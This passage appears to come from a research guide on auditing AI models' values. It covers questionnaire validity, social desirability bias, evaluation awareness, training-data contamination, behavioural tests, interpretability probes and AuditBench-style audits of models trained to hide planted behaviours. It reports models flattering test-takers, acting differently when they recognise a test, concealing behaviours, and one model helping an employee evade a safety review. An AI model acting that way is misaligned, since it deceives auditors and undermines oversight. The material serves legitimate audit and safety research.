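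A model might also assign the benevolent reply the highest probability of the five fixed replies, yet write something quite different when answering freely. To check how natural the fixed replies were, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every query, then ranked all 15 by probability. The most likely fixed reply had a median rank of 4 overall, but between 9 and 11 for both Gemma models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B. The researchers place their measure between a questionnaire and unconstrained writing. It also requires token probabilities, which many providers do not give to outside auditors.

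The study is good evidence that a PVQ profile can be consistent across two questionnaires but not appear in another measure of the same values. It is weaker evidence about what the models would do for users.

### Recognising what an item measures

Song and colleagues next tested whether seven of the models could tell which value an item is about. They showed the models each item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of true matches found, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The average F1 was 0.69 for the 40-item PVQ and 0.83 for the longer Big Five Inventory, but only 0.09 for the replies.

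The questionnaire items come close to naming the values they measure. The portrait about success, for instance, states that being very successful is important to the person. A sentence encoder, software that compares the meanings of texts, matched 78% of the PVQ items to the right value but only 11% of the replies, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. People might also fail to recognise the values in the replies, because the tags came from correlations between ratings, but the study did not test this.

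The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their subject less obvious. The new success portrait describes a person who wants to be near the top when results come out and likes to see others raise their eyebrows.

| | PVQ, original | PVQ, rewritten | Big Five, original | Big Five, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' recognition of the subject (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
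| Variation in ratings explained by the value or trait | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |
| Rank correlation with the reply profile | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

On the Big Five Inventory, the ratings became less consistent within traits in all eight models. On the PVQ, this happened in only five, and the average drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The PVQ test was rather weak because the models still recognised most of the values after the rewriting.

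The rewritten items are also narrower. Someone can care about success without caring about a published ranking, so even an honest person might answer the rewritten items less consistently. Song and colleagues did not test these items on people. The better agreement with the replies is harder to explain by narrower wording, although they report no significance test for it.

An auditor can use disguised items as a check:

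1. Rewrite the items as concrete behaviour and have people answer both versions, to confirm that they still measure the same values.
2. Ask the audited model what each new item measures. If it still knows, the disguise has not worked.
3. Give the model both versions under the same set of prompts and compare the scores.

The model fails if the difference is clearly larger than ordinary rewording would produce. Its profile then describes how it responds when a portrait names a value. The auditor can still make a record claim about those answers, but a claim that the model generally puts benevolence above power would need other evidence. In Song and colleagues' study, the original and rewritten PVQ profiles had an average rank correlation of 0.72, almost the same as the 0.74 between the two official versions. Disguising the items therefore seems to have made the answers less consistent without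 much changing the order of the values.

### What training and personas change

Instruction tuning may teach models to use these cues. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the share of variation explained by the values from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ items, but the share stayed at about 45% on the rewritten items. The effect of tuning was smaller on the rewritten items in all four pairs, with a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest that four pairs can give. The Big Five Inventory showed no consistent pattern.

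Tuning also raised the models' ratings for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding reply scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. If a developer reports that training raised a model's benevolence score by a point, the change may therefore be mostly limited to the model's questionnaire answers.

Persona prompts gave a similar result. The researchers told seven models to answer as men or women, younger or older people, left-wing or right-wing people, and people with or without a university education. They used cosine similarity to compare the changes in value scores with the differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 when the patterns match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item PVQ and −0.03 for the replies.

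In the average for the replies, large figures with opposite signs largely cancel out, such as −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women. This would happen if both personas changed the replies in much the same way, because men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions. On the questionnaires, the changes roughly matched the pattern of differences between real groups but were more than three times as large.

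### Giving the approved answer

A model that recognizes a questionnaire may give answers that others approve of instead of accurate ones, a tendency called social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this bias in models that are now several generations old. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. When the batch grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people.

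When shown five random questions from a personality survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect on its answer to a single question as asking five questions at once, so the shift in its answers probably didn't come only from having other items in the prompt.

The biased answers were reliable by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 on every scale, and the shift persisted when Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items, shuffled them or changed the temperature. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the shift. Averaging over paraphrases and item orders would therefore have produced a more precise estimate of the inflated score. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of recognition in general, because the model can infer what the item is about from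 each equivalent prompt.

A model's answers may not be honest even when it is asked one question at a time. When GPT-4 was given questions this way, it scored 3.00 for extraversion and 2.87 for neuroticism. These scores are so close to the middle of the scale that the model may have been giving neutral answers.

Newer models can produce flattering profiles on request. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people and answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the instruction to impress improved scores on all five traits in all nine models. Because the models were told to look good, this result does not replicate Salecha and colleagues' finding, and it shows how far scores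 can move rather than how far they move in a normal test.

Okada and colleagues also gave the models pairs of about equally desirable statements and asked which was more accurate. In this format, scores shifted significantly for only four of the 45 combinations of model and trait, but they matched the personalities the researchers had assigned somewhat less well.

Direct questions may hide some values more than others. According to Ye and colleagues, earlier research found that models tend not to express less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but do express them in response to indirect prompts. Song and colleagues found the opposite for hedonism, which ranked lower in the replies than in the PVQ, but their result for power matched the earlier research.

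An auditor can give the questionnaire twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction to make a good impression. Suppose a model's power score is 1.4 under ordinary instructions and 1.3 with the added one. The ordinary score might be accurate, or the model might have been giving its most flattering answers both times. The auditor cannot tell which from the questionnaire, and so should not treat the low score as evidence of low interest in power. If the ordinary score were 2.9, the model would not have been giving its most flattering answers under ordinary instructions. But the auditor would also know that one line in a system prompt can lower the score by 1.6 points, and should check that the developer's system prompt contains no such line.

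### Telling a test from ordinary use

A model might also behave differently whenever a conversation looks like a test, whether or not it recognises the value being measured. In 2025, developers and outside testers reported that some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like an evaluation. Those reports mostly concern tests of behaviour, which are much harder to recognise as tests than questionnaire items are.

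An auditor can check whether signs of a test change the model's answers by asking about the same content with and without them. In one version, the model gets the portrait about success and a sentence saying that this is a test of its values. In another, a user writing a short introduction to the assistant for colleagues asks whether it would be fair to mention that it likes to impress people. Several intermediate versions, such as the portrait alone, would help show which feature of the prompt matters.

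If the answers become more favourable when signs of a test are present, the score holds only for test conditions and cannot support a behaviour claim. It may not support a comparison claim either, because models can shift by different amounts. When Salecha and colleagues increased the number of questions in the prompt from one to ten, GPT-4's scores moved by 1.06 human standard deviations and Llama 2's by 0.18, so a comparison of the two models would have depended on how many questions were asked. If the answers stay the same, the auditor learns less, because the model may have recognised every version as a test.

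### Questionnaires in the training data

The PVQ has been online for years and thousands of papers cite it, so it is probably in models' training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure 21 models' familiarity with the PVQ and three other questionnaires. The results for the 40-item PVQ, averaged over the models, were as follows.

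| Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number | Similarity of 0.37 to the real item | 0.41 for a plain definition of the value |
| Fill in a missing keyword | 57% correct | 41% for the weakest models (10th percentile) |
| Say how many points each answer scores | Error of 0.28 points | 1.94 for guessing |
| Choose the answer that gives a requested score | Error of 0.35 points | 2.17 for guessing |

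The researchers conclude that the PVQ is strongly contaminated, but only some of their evidence shows that models have seen it. The models' attempts to write out the items were no closer to the originals than dictionary-style definitions. Keywords are often easy to guess because many portraits express the same idea twice. An attentive reader who had never seen the PVQ could also do the last two tasks. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5, whose attempts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.56 across the four questionnaires, compared with 0.32 for definitions.

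The last row matters most for an audit, whatever the reason for it. A model that can choose the answer for any requested score could consistently produce whatever profile its training had rewarded. Han, Song and colleagues did not test whether models do this when nobody requests a score.

The auditor can repeat the first two tasks on the model under audit and write new items in the same style for a better comparison. If the model completes the published items much more accurately than the new ones, it has probably seen the questionnaire. Its answers may still be right, since people who have read the PVQ can still answer it honestly, but the auditor should no longer rely on the published items alone.

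The auditor next tests the new items on people, to check that they measure the same values as the published ones, and then scores the model on them. If the profiles from the new and published items agree within their margins of error, familiarity with the published wording has probably not shaped the score, though the model may still recognise which values are being measured. If the published items give a clearly more favourable profile, the auditor should not use that profile to compare models or support claims about behaviour. The developer could have trained the model on the questionnaire, but the auditor cannot tell from the scores whether this was deliberate.

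New items stay unfamiliar to models only while they are private. Value Portrait has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on it too. An auditor who sends unpublished items to a model on the developer's servers also gives the developer a copy. The auditor should either get the developer's agreement not to train on those items or write new ones for the next audit.

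## What behavioural and interpretability tests can show instead

An auditor can give the model ordinary work and examine the results, rather than write more questionnaire items. An auditor with access to the model's files can also look for internal activity linked to a value.

### Sources of behavioural evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its model rarely takes decisions away from users. An auditor could test the claim with:

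- **Realistic requests.** The model drafts letters or gives advice, and the auditor counts replies that settle something the user had left open.
- **Choices between values.** The task sets one value against another, such as obeying a rule against helping a user, so that the model cannot satisfy both.
- **Agentic tasks.** The model works with files, email or other tools, and the auditor checks the log for permissions it gave itself.
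- **Real conversations.** The auditor draws a random sample from the product's logs and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

The first three let the auditor create rare but important situations. Only the random sample shows how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and it has to be large. If 300 conversations contain no example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

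The auditor may also want to know what triggers a behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such triggers, mainly using real user prompts. One model flags an unexpected behaviour in another, edits the prompt in five to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review, and the investigation traced this to a system prompt line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". An investigation costs about $1 to $2. For a value audit, this result could be more useful than an overall score because it identifies an instruction that the developer can remove.

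### Four measures of authoritarian leanings

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) compares questionnaire answers with behaviour in 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. It studies three parts of authoritarianism: support for harming people when an authority approves, submission to authority, and strong commitment to traditional norms. The closed questionnaire used 15 published scales with fixed answer options. In the open version, models responded to the same statements in their own words, and three other models judged whether each response agreed with the statement.

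The researchers also wrote 120 vignettes, short scenarios in which a model chose one of five actions. Finally, they gave each model 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, without asking for a particular viewpoint. A separate judge model checked whether the replies endorsed authoritarian views without enough criticism.

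All the models agreed with a substantial share of authoritarian statements on the questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often in response to realistic requests, where the highest rate was 7.7%. The questionnaires could still be useful despite this gap if they ranked the models correctly. The researchers tested this by correlating each measure with the realistic rate across 14 models, leaving out three from intermediate stages of training.

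| Method | Correlation with realistic requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open questionnaire answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Vignettes | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Closed questionnaire answers | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |

Open answers tracked the realistic setting best, and closed answers, the format of most value questionnaires, did not track it at all. But the intervals are wide and overlap, so the study cannot establish that open answers are better than vignettes. The researchers describe a bootstrap that resamples runs, tasks and human annotations. If it did not also resample models, the uncertainty about other models would be even larger than the intervals suggest.

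Part of the advantage of open answers could come from the scoring. One of the three judges of the open answers was a version of Google's Gemma 4, and the realistic replies were judged by another version that the researchers had trained further. If Gemma 4 consistently mis-scores a certain model's answers because of their style, both rates for that model would shift together and raise the correlation. This cannot explain the result for vignettes, which needed no judge.

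Reversing the answer options had little effect on average. It raised the closed result by 0.03 and lowered the open one by 0.03, and both intervals included zero. An average can hide opposite shifts in individual models, so the correlation between results in the two orders is more informative. It was 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for open ones. An auditor who chose the more consistent method would therefore have picked the closed questionnaire, the one that failed to predict behaviour.

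Einwiller and colleagues also tried to predict each model's realistic rate from the other three measures combined. The typical error was 1.3 percentage points, which is large when most rates are only a few per cent. They conclude that the three measures are useful but cannot replace realistic tests when precision matters.

### Coverage, scoring and detection

Any set of tasks leaves out some situations. AuAu used single requests in English, not long conversations. It also tested the models without system prompts, the instructions that companies add to their products, except in one experiment where the prompt told each model to promote authoritarian views secretly. In the realistic setting, that prompt greatly increased authoritarian replies in every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5. An audit of a model without its system prompt may therefore provide little evidence about a product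 that uses one.

A total score can also hide differences between situations. Models rarely supported authoritarian aggression in their open questionnaire answers but often chose aggressive actions in the vignettes, so testing only one would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Scoring is harder than on a questionnaire because someone has to interpret each reply. When Einwiller and colleagues compared the judges of open answers with 200 human annotations, the judges caught only 38% of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for these errors with

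*true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), or 20%. The correction assumes that the judges recognise authoritarian answers equally well from every model. If they caught 48% of one model's authoritarian answers instead of 38%, its true rate would be about 16%. Dividing by 0.35 also magnifies small errors. The corrected rate for GigaChat, a Russian model, was 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%.

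The researchers had 296 annotated replies to the realistic requests and trained the judge on 80% of them, which left about 59 for testing. Even if all 59 were harmless and the judge cleared every one, its false positive rate could still be as high as 5%, which is more than the measured rate of authoritarian replies for most models. Cut-offs for automated judges, such as those of Choi and colleagues, do not solve this problem, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

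Models and their developers may also detect a behavioural test. Einwiller and colleagues did not hide who they were, and they point out that a company could in principle give auditors a different model from the one it gives users, though they saw no evidence of this. An auditor can reduce this risk by testing through an ordinary customer account.

### From an internal pattern to a value

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces text. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers, that corresponds to a value such as benevolence.

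The first is to find the direction by comparing examples that express the value with examples that do not:

*direction = mean activations for replies that express the value − mean activations for replies that do not*

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for instance, takes its pairs of replies from scenarios in which Schwartz's values conflict. In each pair, only one reply strongly expresses the chosen value.

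Next, researchers test the direction on new replies. They multiply each reply's activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. A direction used this way is called a probe, and replies that express more of the value should score higher. For an audit, the new replies should differ from the original examples in topic and wording. Otherwise, a probe that tracks something incidental, such as a warmer tone, could still pass the test.

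A probe that passes could still be detecting something that only accompanies the value. Researchers therefore steer the model, adding the direction to its activations as it writes, and check whether its behaviour changes. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tests steering on two versions of the PVQ and on dilemmas that force a choice between values, in more than one language. The dilemmas are important because a direction that changes only PVQ ratings might have more to do with filling in questionnaires than with benevolence.

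### Value neurons

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons related to values, rather than a direction. Neurons are the small units that make up a layer. The researchers used four open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and studied Schwartz's four larger groups of values. Each model read a description of a person with certain values, or the opposite values, and then answered questions about everyday situations as that person. The researchers counted a neuron as value-related if it was active at least 3 percentage points more often under one description than under its opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met this standard.

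The researchers then strengthened the neurons for one side of a value and suppressed those for the other. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers expressed the value. On the 40-item PVQ, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.55 for openness to change when the edit favoured that value and 2.23 when it favoured the opposite. For self-enhancement, the scores were 3.95 and 1.23. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

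The random control rules out the possibility that any edit would change the scores. The same neurons affected answers to both the PVQ and the everyday questions, so the two sets of answers seem to share some internal causes. But the prompts used to find the neurons told the model to forget who it was and immerse itself in the value described. The neurons may therefore help a model play a person with certain values, and its ordinary behaviour may depend on something else.

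Neurons chosen by three other methods also produced high scores after editing, from 4.05 to 4.28 for openness to change on the PVQ. Those sets may overlap with the one Su and colleagues found, but the result is a reason not to assume that any one set is where a model stores a value. Larger edits can also damage the text, which is partly why the researchers chose the 3-point threshold.

### Successful steering is not enough

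A direction can change a model's behaviour without representing the value it is named after. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used Schwartz's circle to test whether directions represent values. If they do, directions for neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, should be similar, and those for opposing values should differ. The researchers extracted directions for 20 values from about 26,000 examples and compared their similarities with those the circle predicts.

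In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, directions based on average differences in activations usually matched the circle moderately well, with correlations of up to 0.51. Directions trained to produce the desired output steered the model about equally well, but their correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12. These directions may have relied on shortcuts, such as favouring certain words. In the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what users get, the best correlation fell to 0.33.

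The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ suggests. Twenty values form 190 pairs, and the calculation appears to treat these pairs as independent, although each value's direction appears in 19 of them. The comparison between methods is still useful. An auditor who receives a "benevolence direction" should ask whether steering along it also changes related and opposing values as expected.

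The auditor should also ask which behaviour the direction covers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks directions for character traits as a model learns. Most of the change happens early, but the directions keep developing, and the differences correspond to different versions of the trait. "Evil", for example, can mean harming people for pleasure or harming them as a means to something else. An auditor should therefore retest a direction from an earlier version of a model before applying it to the current one.

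### Asking the question changes the measurement

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found a problem with validating a questionnaire by reading a probe while the model answers it. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During 100 conversations with each model, they asked it to rate these states from 0 to 9 and read the probes before and after each question.

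The probes passed two reasonable checks. When the researchers steered a model along the probe for a state, a judge correctly picked the reply that expressed more of that state in 63% to 97% of cases. Replies written under an instruction to express a state also scored higher on that state's probe for every model and state, and the difference was significant in 31 of 32 cases.

Even so, the ratings contained little information about the model's state before the question. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards. Asking the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as much, so the change did not depend on asking about feelings.

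These were emotional states, not values, and the probes may have missed part of what the models were reporting. The finding still matters for a value audit because a match between a PVQ rating and a probe reading taken during the answer could reflect only how the model is handling the question. To learn about ordinary use, the auditor should take probe readings while the model does a user's task.

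The study also shows why steering tests need random controls. Steering along a probe usually changed the model's rating, but in the two smallest Llama models, only four of the eight probes had a larger effect than any of the 20 random directions.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Nobody knows for certain what values a commercial model has, so researchers test audit methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

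An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many machine-written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
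| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

The results of the automated test conversations depend heavily on which scenarios they cover, and these were largely about sabotage. With the summaries, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone, partly because it spent less time asking its own questions.

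These success rates are not enough to interpret a positive finding, because the main results give no false alarm rate for models without a planted behaviour. The scoring also did not penalise wrong guesses, so a successful run could contain nine of them. False alarms did happen, since models steered towards honesty often admitted to problems they did not have.

Suppose 10% of models have a certain hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it in 58% of those models but also reports it in 20% of the models without it. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 58 and wrongly flag 180, so a positive finding would be right only about a quarter of the time. A clean result would lower the probability that a model has the behaviour from 10% to about 5.5%. The 10% and the 20% are invented, but an auditor needs some estimate of both before relying on a result.

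Success with planted behaviours may also overstate what the tools can do. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but internal tools still found the habit much more easily after some training methods than others. It was often hardest to find when they had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how unwanted values arise.

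Karvonen and colleagues tested behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked a strong model to predict whether a prompt edit would change another model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that read activations than with the conversation alone, and predictors from other companies gave the same result. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. However, the test did not allow steering and covered only behaviours whose causes prompt edits could reveal, so it leaves open whether internal tools help when there is no simpler way to find the cause.

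### Internal measurements in system cards

Developers already use such measurements in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability tools to look for things the models did not say, including awareness of being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score them, and negative emotions.

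An outside auditor would find these questions hard to answer from behaviour alone, which is a good reason to try internal tools. The same difficulty means that nobody can check the tools' answers directly, and Karvonen and colleagues note that most examples in the cards come with caution about how far to trust the tools. A report that a model showed no internal sign of recognising a test should therefore include evidence that the tool detects such recognition when researchers know it is present.

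### Comparing the evidence

| | Questionnaire | Behavioural tests | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to send prompts | The product with its system prompt and tools; logs for real conversations | The model's activations, and the ability to change them |
| Main costs | A few thousand short replies | Writing tasks, running them and checking the scoring | Specialists, computing power, example data and behavioural tests for comparison |
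| What it can establish | How the model answers questions about itself | How often the model does something in the situations tested | Whether an internal pattern affects the outputs tested |
| How it typically fails | Answers are stable but unrelated to behaviour | Tasks miss an important situation, or the judge misreads replies | The pattern changes outputs without representing the value |

The reply probabilities Song and colleagues used fall between the first two columns. The scenarios Taubenfeld and colleagues used count as behavioural tests, but they cover only the advice a model gives.

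Internal measurements are most useful for explaining a behaviour or looking for one that behavioural tests might have missed. They are not automatically stronger evidence than behaviour, because they depend on behavioural tests for validation, and an auditor who wants to know how often a model takes over decisions can count the cases directly. Outside auditors also usually lack the access to run these measurements on a commercial model, so they have to rely on the developer to run them and then check the developer's work.

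An auditor should ask for the same information about uncertainty in all three cases. The standard error of a behaviour rate is calculated like that of a questionnaire score, with tasks in place of prompts. Suppose a model takes over the user's decision in 20% of replies, with a variance of 0.06 between tasks and 0.10 between runs. Running 20 tasks ten times each gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, while running 200 tasks once each gives 2.8 points for the same number of replies. Neither figure includes the judge's errors, which the auditor has to estimate from replies that people have scored.

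Extracting an internal direction from a new set of examples is the equivalent of repeating a questionnaire with a new prompt. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their extraction with 200 new examples per value and again with paraphrased ones. The variation Su and colleagues report seems to come from scoring the answers ten times, so it does not show whether other descriptions of the same value would lead to the same neurons. A developer who reports an internal measurement should repeat the whole procedure with new examples and report the spread of the results, along with the effects of random directions or neurons.

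Investigations by an automated agent vary between runs too. If an agent finds a planted behaviour in eight of 16 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is roughly 25% to 75%. A report of a single clean investigation gives the auditor about as little information on variance as a questionnaire score from a single prompt.

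## When an auditor should accept, limit or reject questionnaire evidence

An auditor with a questionnaire score, an estimate of its uncertainty and perhaps some behavioural results still has to decide what to conclude. Several published rules and proposals cover parts of this decision, although they were written mainly for tests of people or of AI capabilities.

### What existing rules require

The main professional rules for psychological tests are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by American associations of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). The 2014 edition is free to download from their *Open Access files*. According to NCME's *President's Message* (2026), a revision was on track in June for public comment in early autumn.

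Under the Standards, anyone who recommends a particular use of a score must state that use clearly and support it with evidence, and anyone who uses the score in a new way must justify that use. A supplier who presents a chatbot's PVQ profile as a sign of good conduct, rather than Schwartz, therefore has to show that the PVQ predicts what chatbots do. When a test produces several scores, as the PVQ does, each one needs its own evidence of reliability.

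The Standards describe measurement error as the variation in one person's scores over repeated testing. People can rarely take a test dozens of times, so psychologists usually estimate an average error for a whole population. An auditor can give a model the same questionnaire as often as the budget allows, so this part of the Standards is easier to meet for models than for people. The Standards leave the amount of evidence to professional judgement, and note that higher stakes may call for more.

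Guidance on language models has concentrated on capabilities. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2, for comment. Its practices are voluntary and cover benchmarks that software can run and score, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. In a companion report, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate the sources of variation in benchmark results, much as generalizability theory does. NIST illustrates their method with 22 models and three benchmarks whose questions have right answers, unlike those in a value questionnaire.

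NIST has since published more drafts. One from August, which ANSI (2026) describes, gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations around the concepts they want to measure, which could presumably include values. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, covers uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI. NIST still lists the reliability and validity of measuring instruments among its open research questions.

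*Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, builds on AI 800-2. It recommends defining the concept to be measured in advance and considering whether the test is meant to predict a real-world outcome or only to measure something abstract. However, it doesn't cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, or the interpretation of results, and an auditor with a value questionnaire needs help with both.

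The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers propensities, including power-seeking and disregard for fundamental rights. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. The Code gives no numerical criteria for these. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, some from psychology, that may help to achieve all three.

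Some of the Code's other commitments would help in a questionnaire audit. Tests must match the way people are expected to use the model. A developer who argues that a new model is no riskier than an older one must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. Developers also may not store or analyse outside evaluators' test inputs without permission, which would help keep unpublished questionnaire items private. But the European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

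None of these documents sets a minimum consistency for a language model's questionnaire score, and no other published source seems to set one. Existing cut-offs come from individual studies or from conventions for human tests. An auditor who rejects a score as too inconsistent therefore has to justify the limit based on the decision the score will inform.

### AI Assurance Levels

Confidence in a score also depends on what the developer let the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

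| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; several versions of the model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Months; output probabilities, samples of logs and interviews with staff | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to the models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
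| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or tampered with the hardware supply |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The other two levels are not yet feasible.

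At AAL-1, an auditor could run a questionnaire independently but would have to trust the developer's claim that customers get the same version of the model. At AAL-2, the auditor would check this claim and could also find out whether the developer had reported only its most favourable results. A higher level gives more certainty that a score is genuine, but even an AAL-4 audit of a PVQ profile would establish only how the model answered the questionnaire.

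Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit conclusions should lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model to go out of date faster than findings about a company's security systems or management. A questionnaire score is a finding about a model, so the auditor should name the model version tested and state which changes would require a new test.

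### A decision procedure

The procedure below combines these rules with the research on questionnaires, and no published standard contains it. If a score fails a step, the auditor repeats the measurement, uses the score only to support a record claim about what the model answered, or rejects the score.

| Step | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the claim | Is the claim specific enough to turn out false? | Return it to the supplier, and reject it if nobody can make it specific |
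| 2. Check the reporting | Could someone else recalculate the score? | Obtain the missing material or repeat the test; if neither is possible, reject |
| 3. Check the uncertainty against the decision | Is the risk of a wrong conclusion below the limit set in advance? | Repeat with more prompts; if that doesn't help, restrict to a record claim |
| 4. Check that answers respond to content | Do the ratings depend on what the items say? | Restrict to a record claim |
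| 5. Ask for behavioural support | If the claim is about behaviour, do suitable tests support it? | Without tests, restrict to what the questionnaire supports; if the tests contradict the claim, reject it |

A record claim needs only the first two steps, and a comparison claim needs the first four. An auditor who already has good behavioural tests for a behaviour claim can start with those tests.

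In step 1, the auditor separates compound claims and records the smallest difference that would matter and the acceptable risk. In step 2, the auditor uses the reporting list given with the uncertainty formulas. Failing step 2 is more serious than failing step 3 or 4, because the auditor cannot confirm even a record claim without the prompts and the original replies.

Step 3 uses the standard error, which is more useful than a reliability coefficient for most purposes, according to a National Academies Press book on educational testing, and particularly important when high-stakes decisions about students depend on a score. A supplier who keeps repeating the test will eventually get an interval that looks good, so the auditor should limit the number of repeats in advance and combine the results of all of them rather than keep only the last.

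Step 4 uses the checks from the discussion of consistency thresholds, such as reverse-worded items and role-play. If a model fails them, or if disguised or unpublished items produce a clearly different profile, more runs cannot fix the problem.

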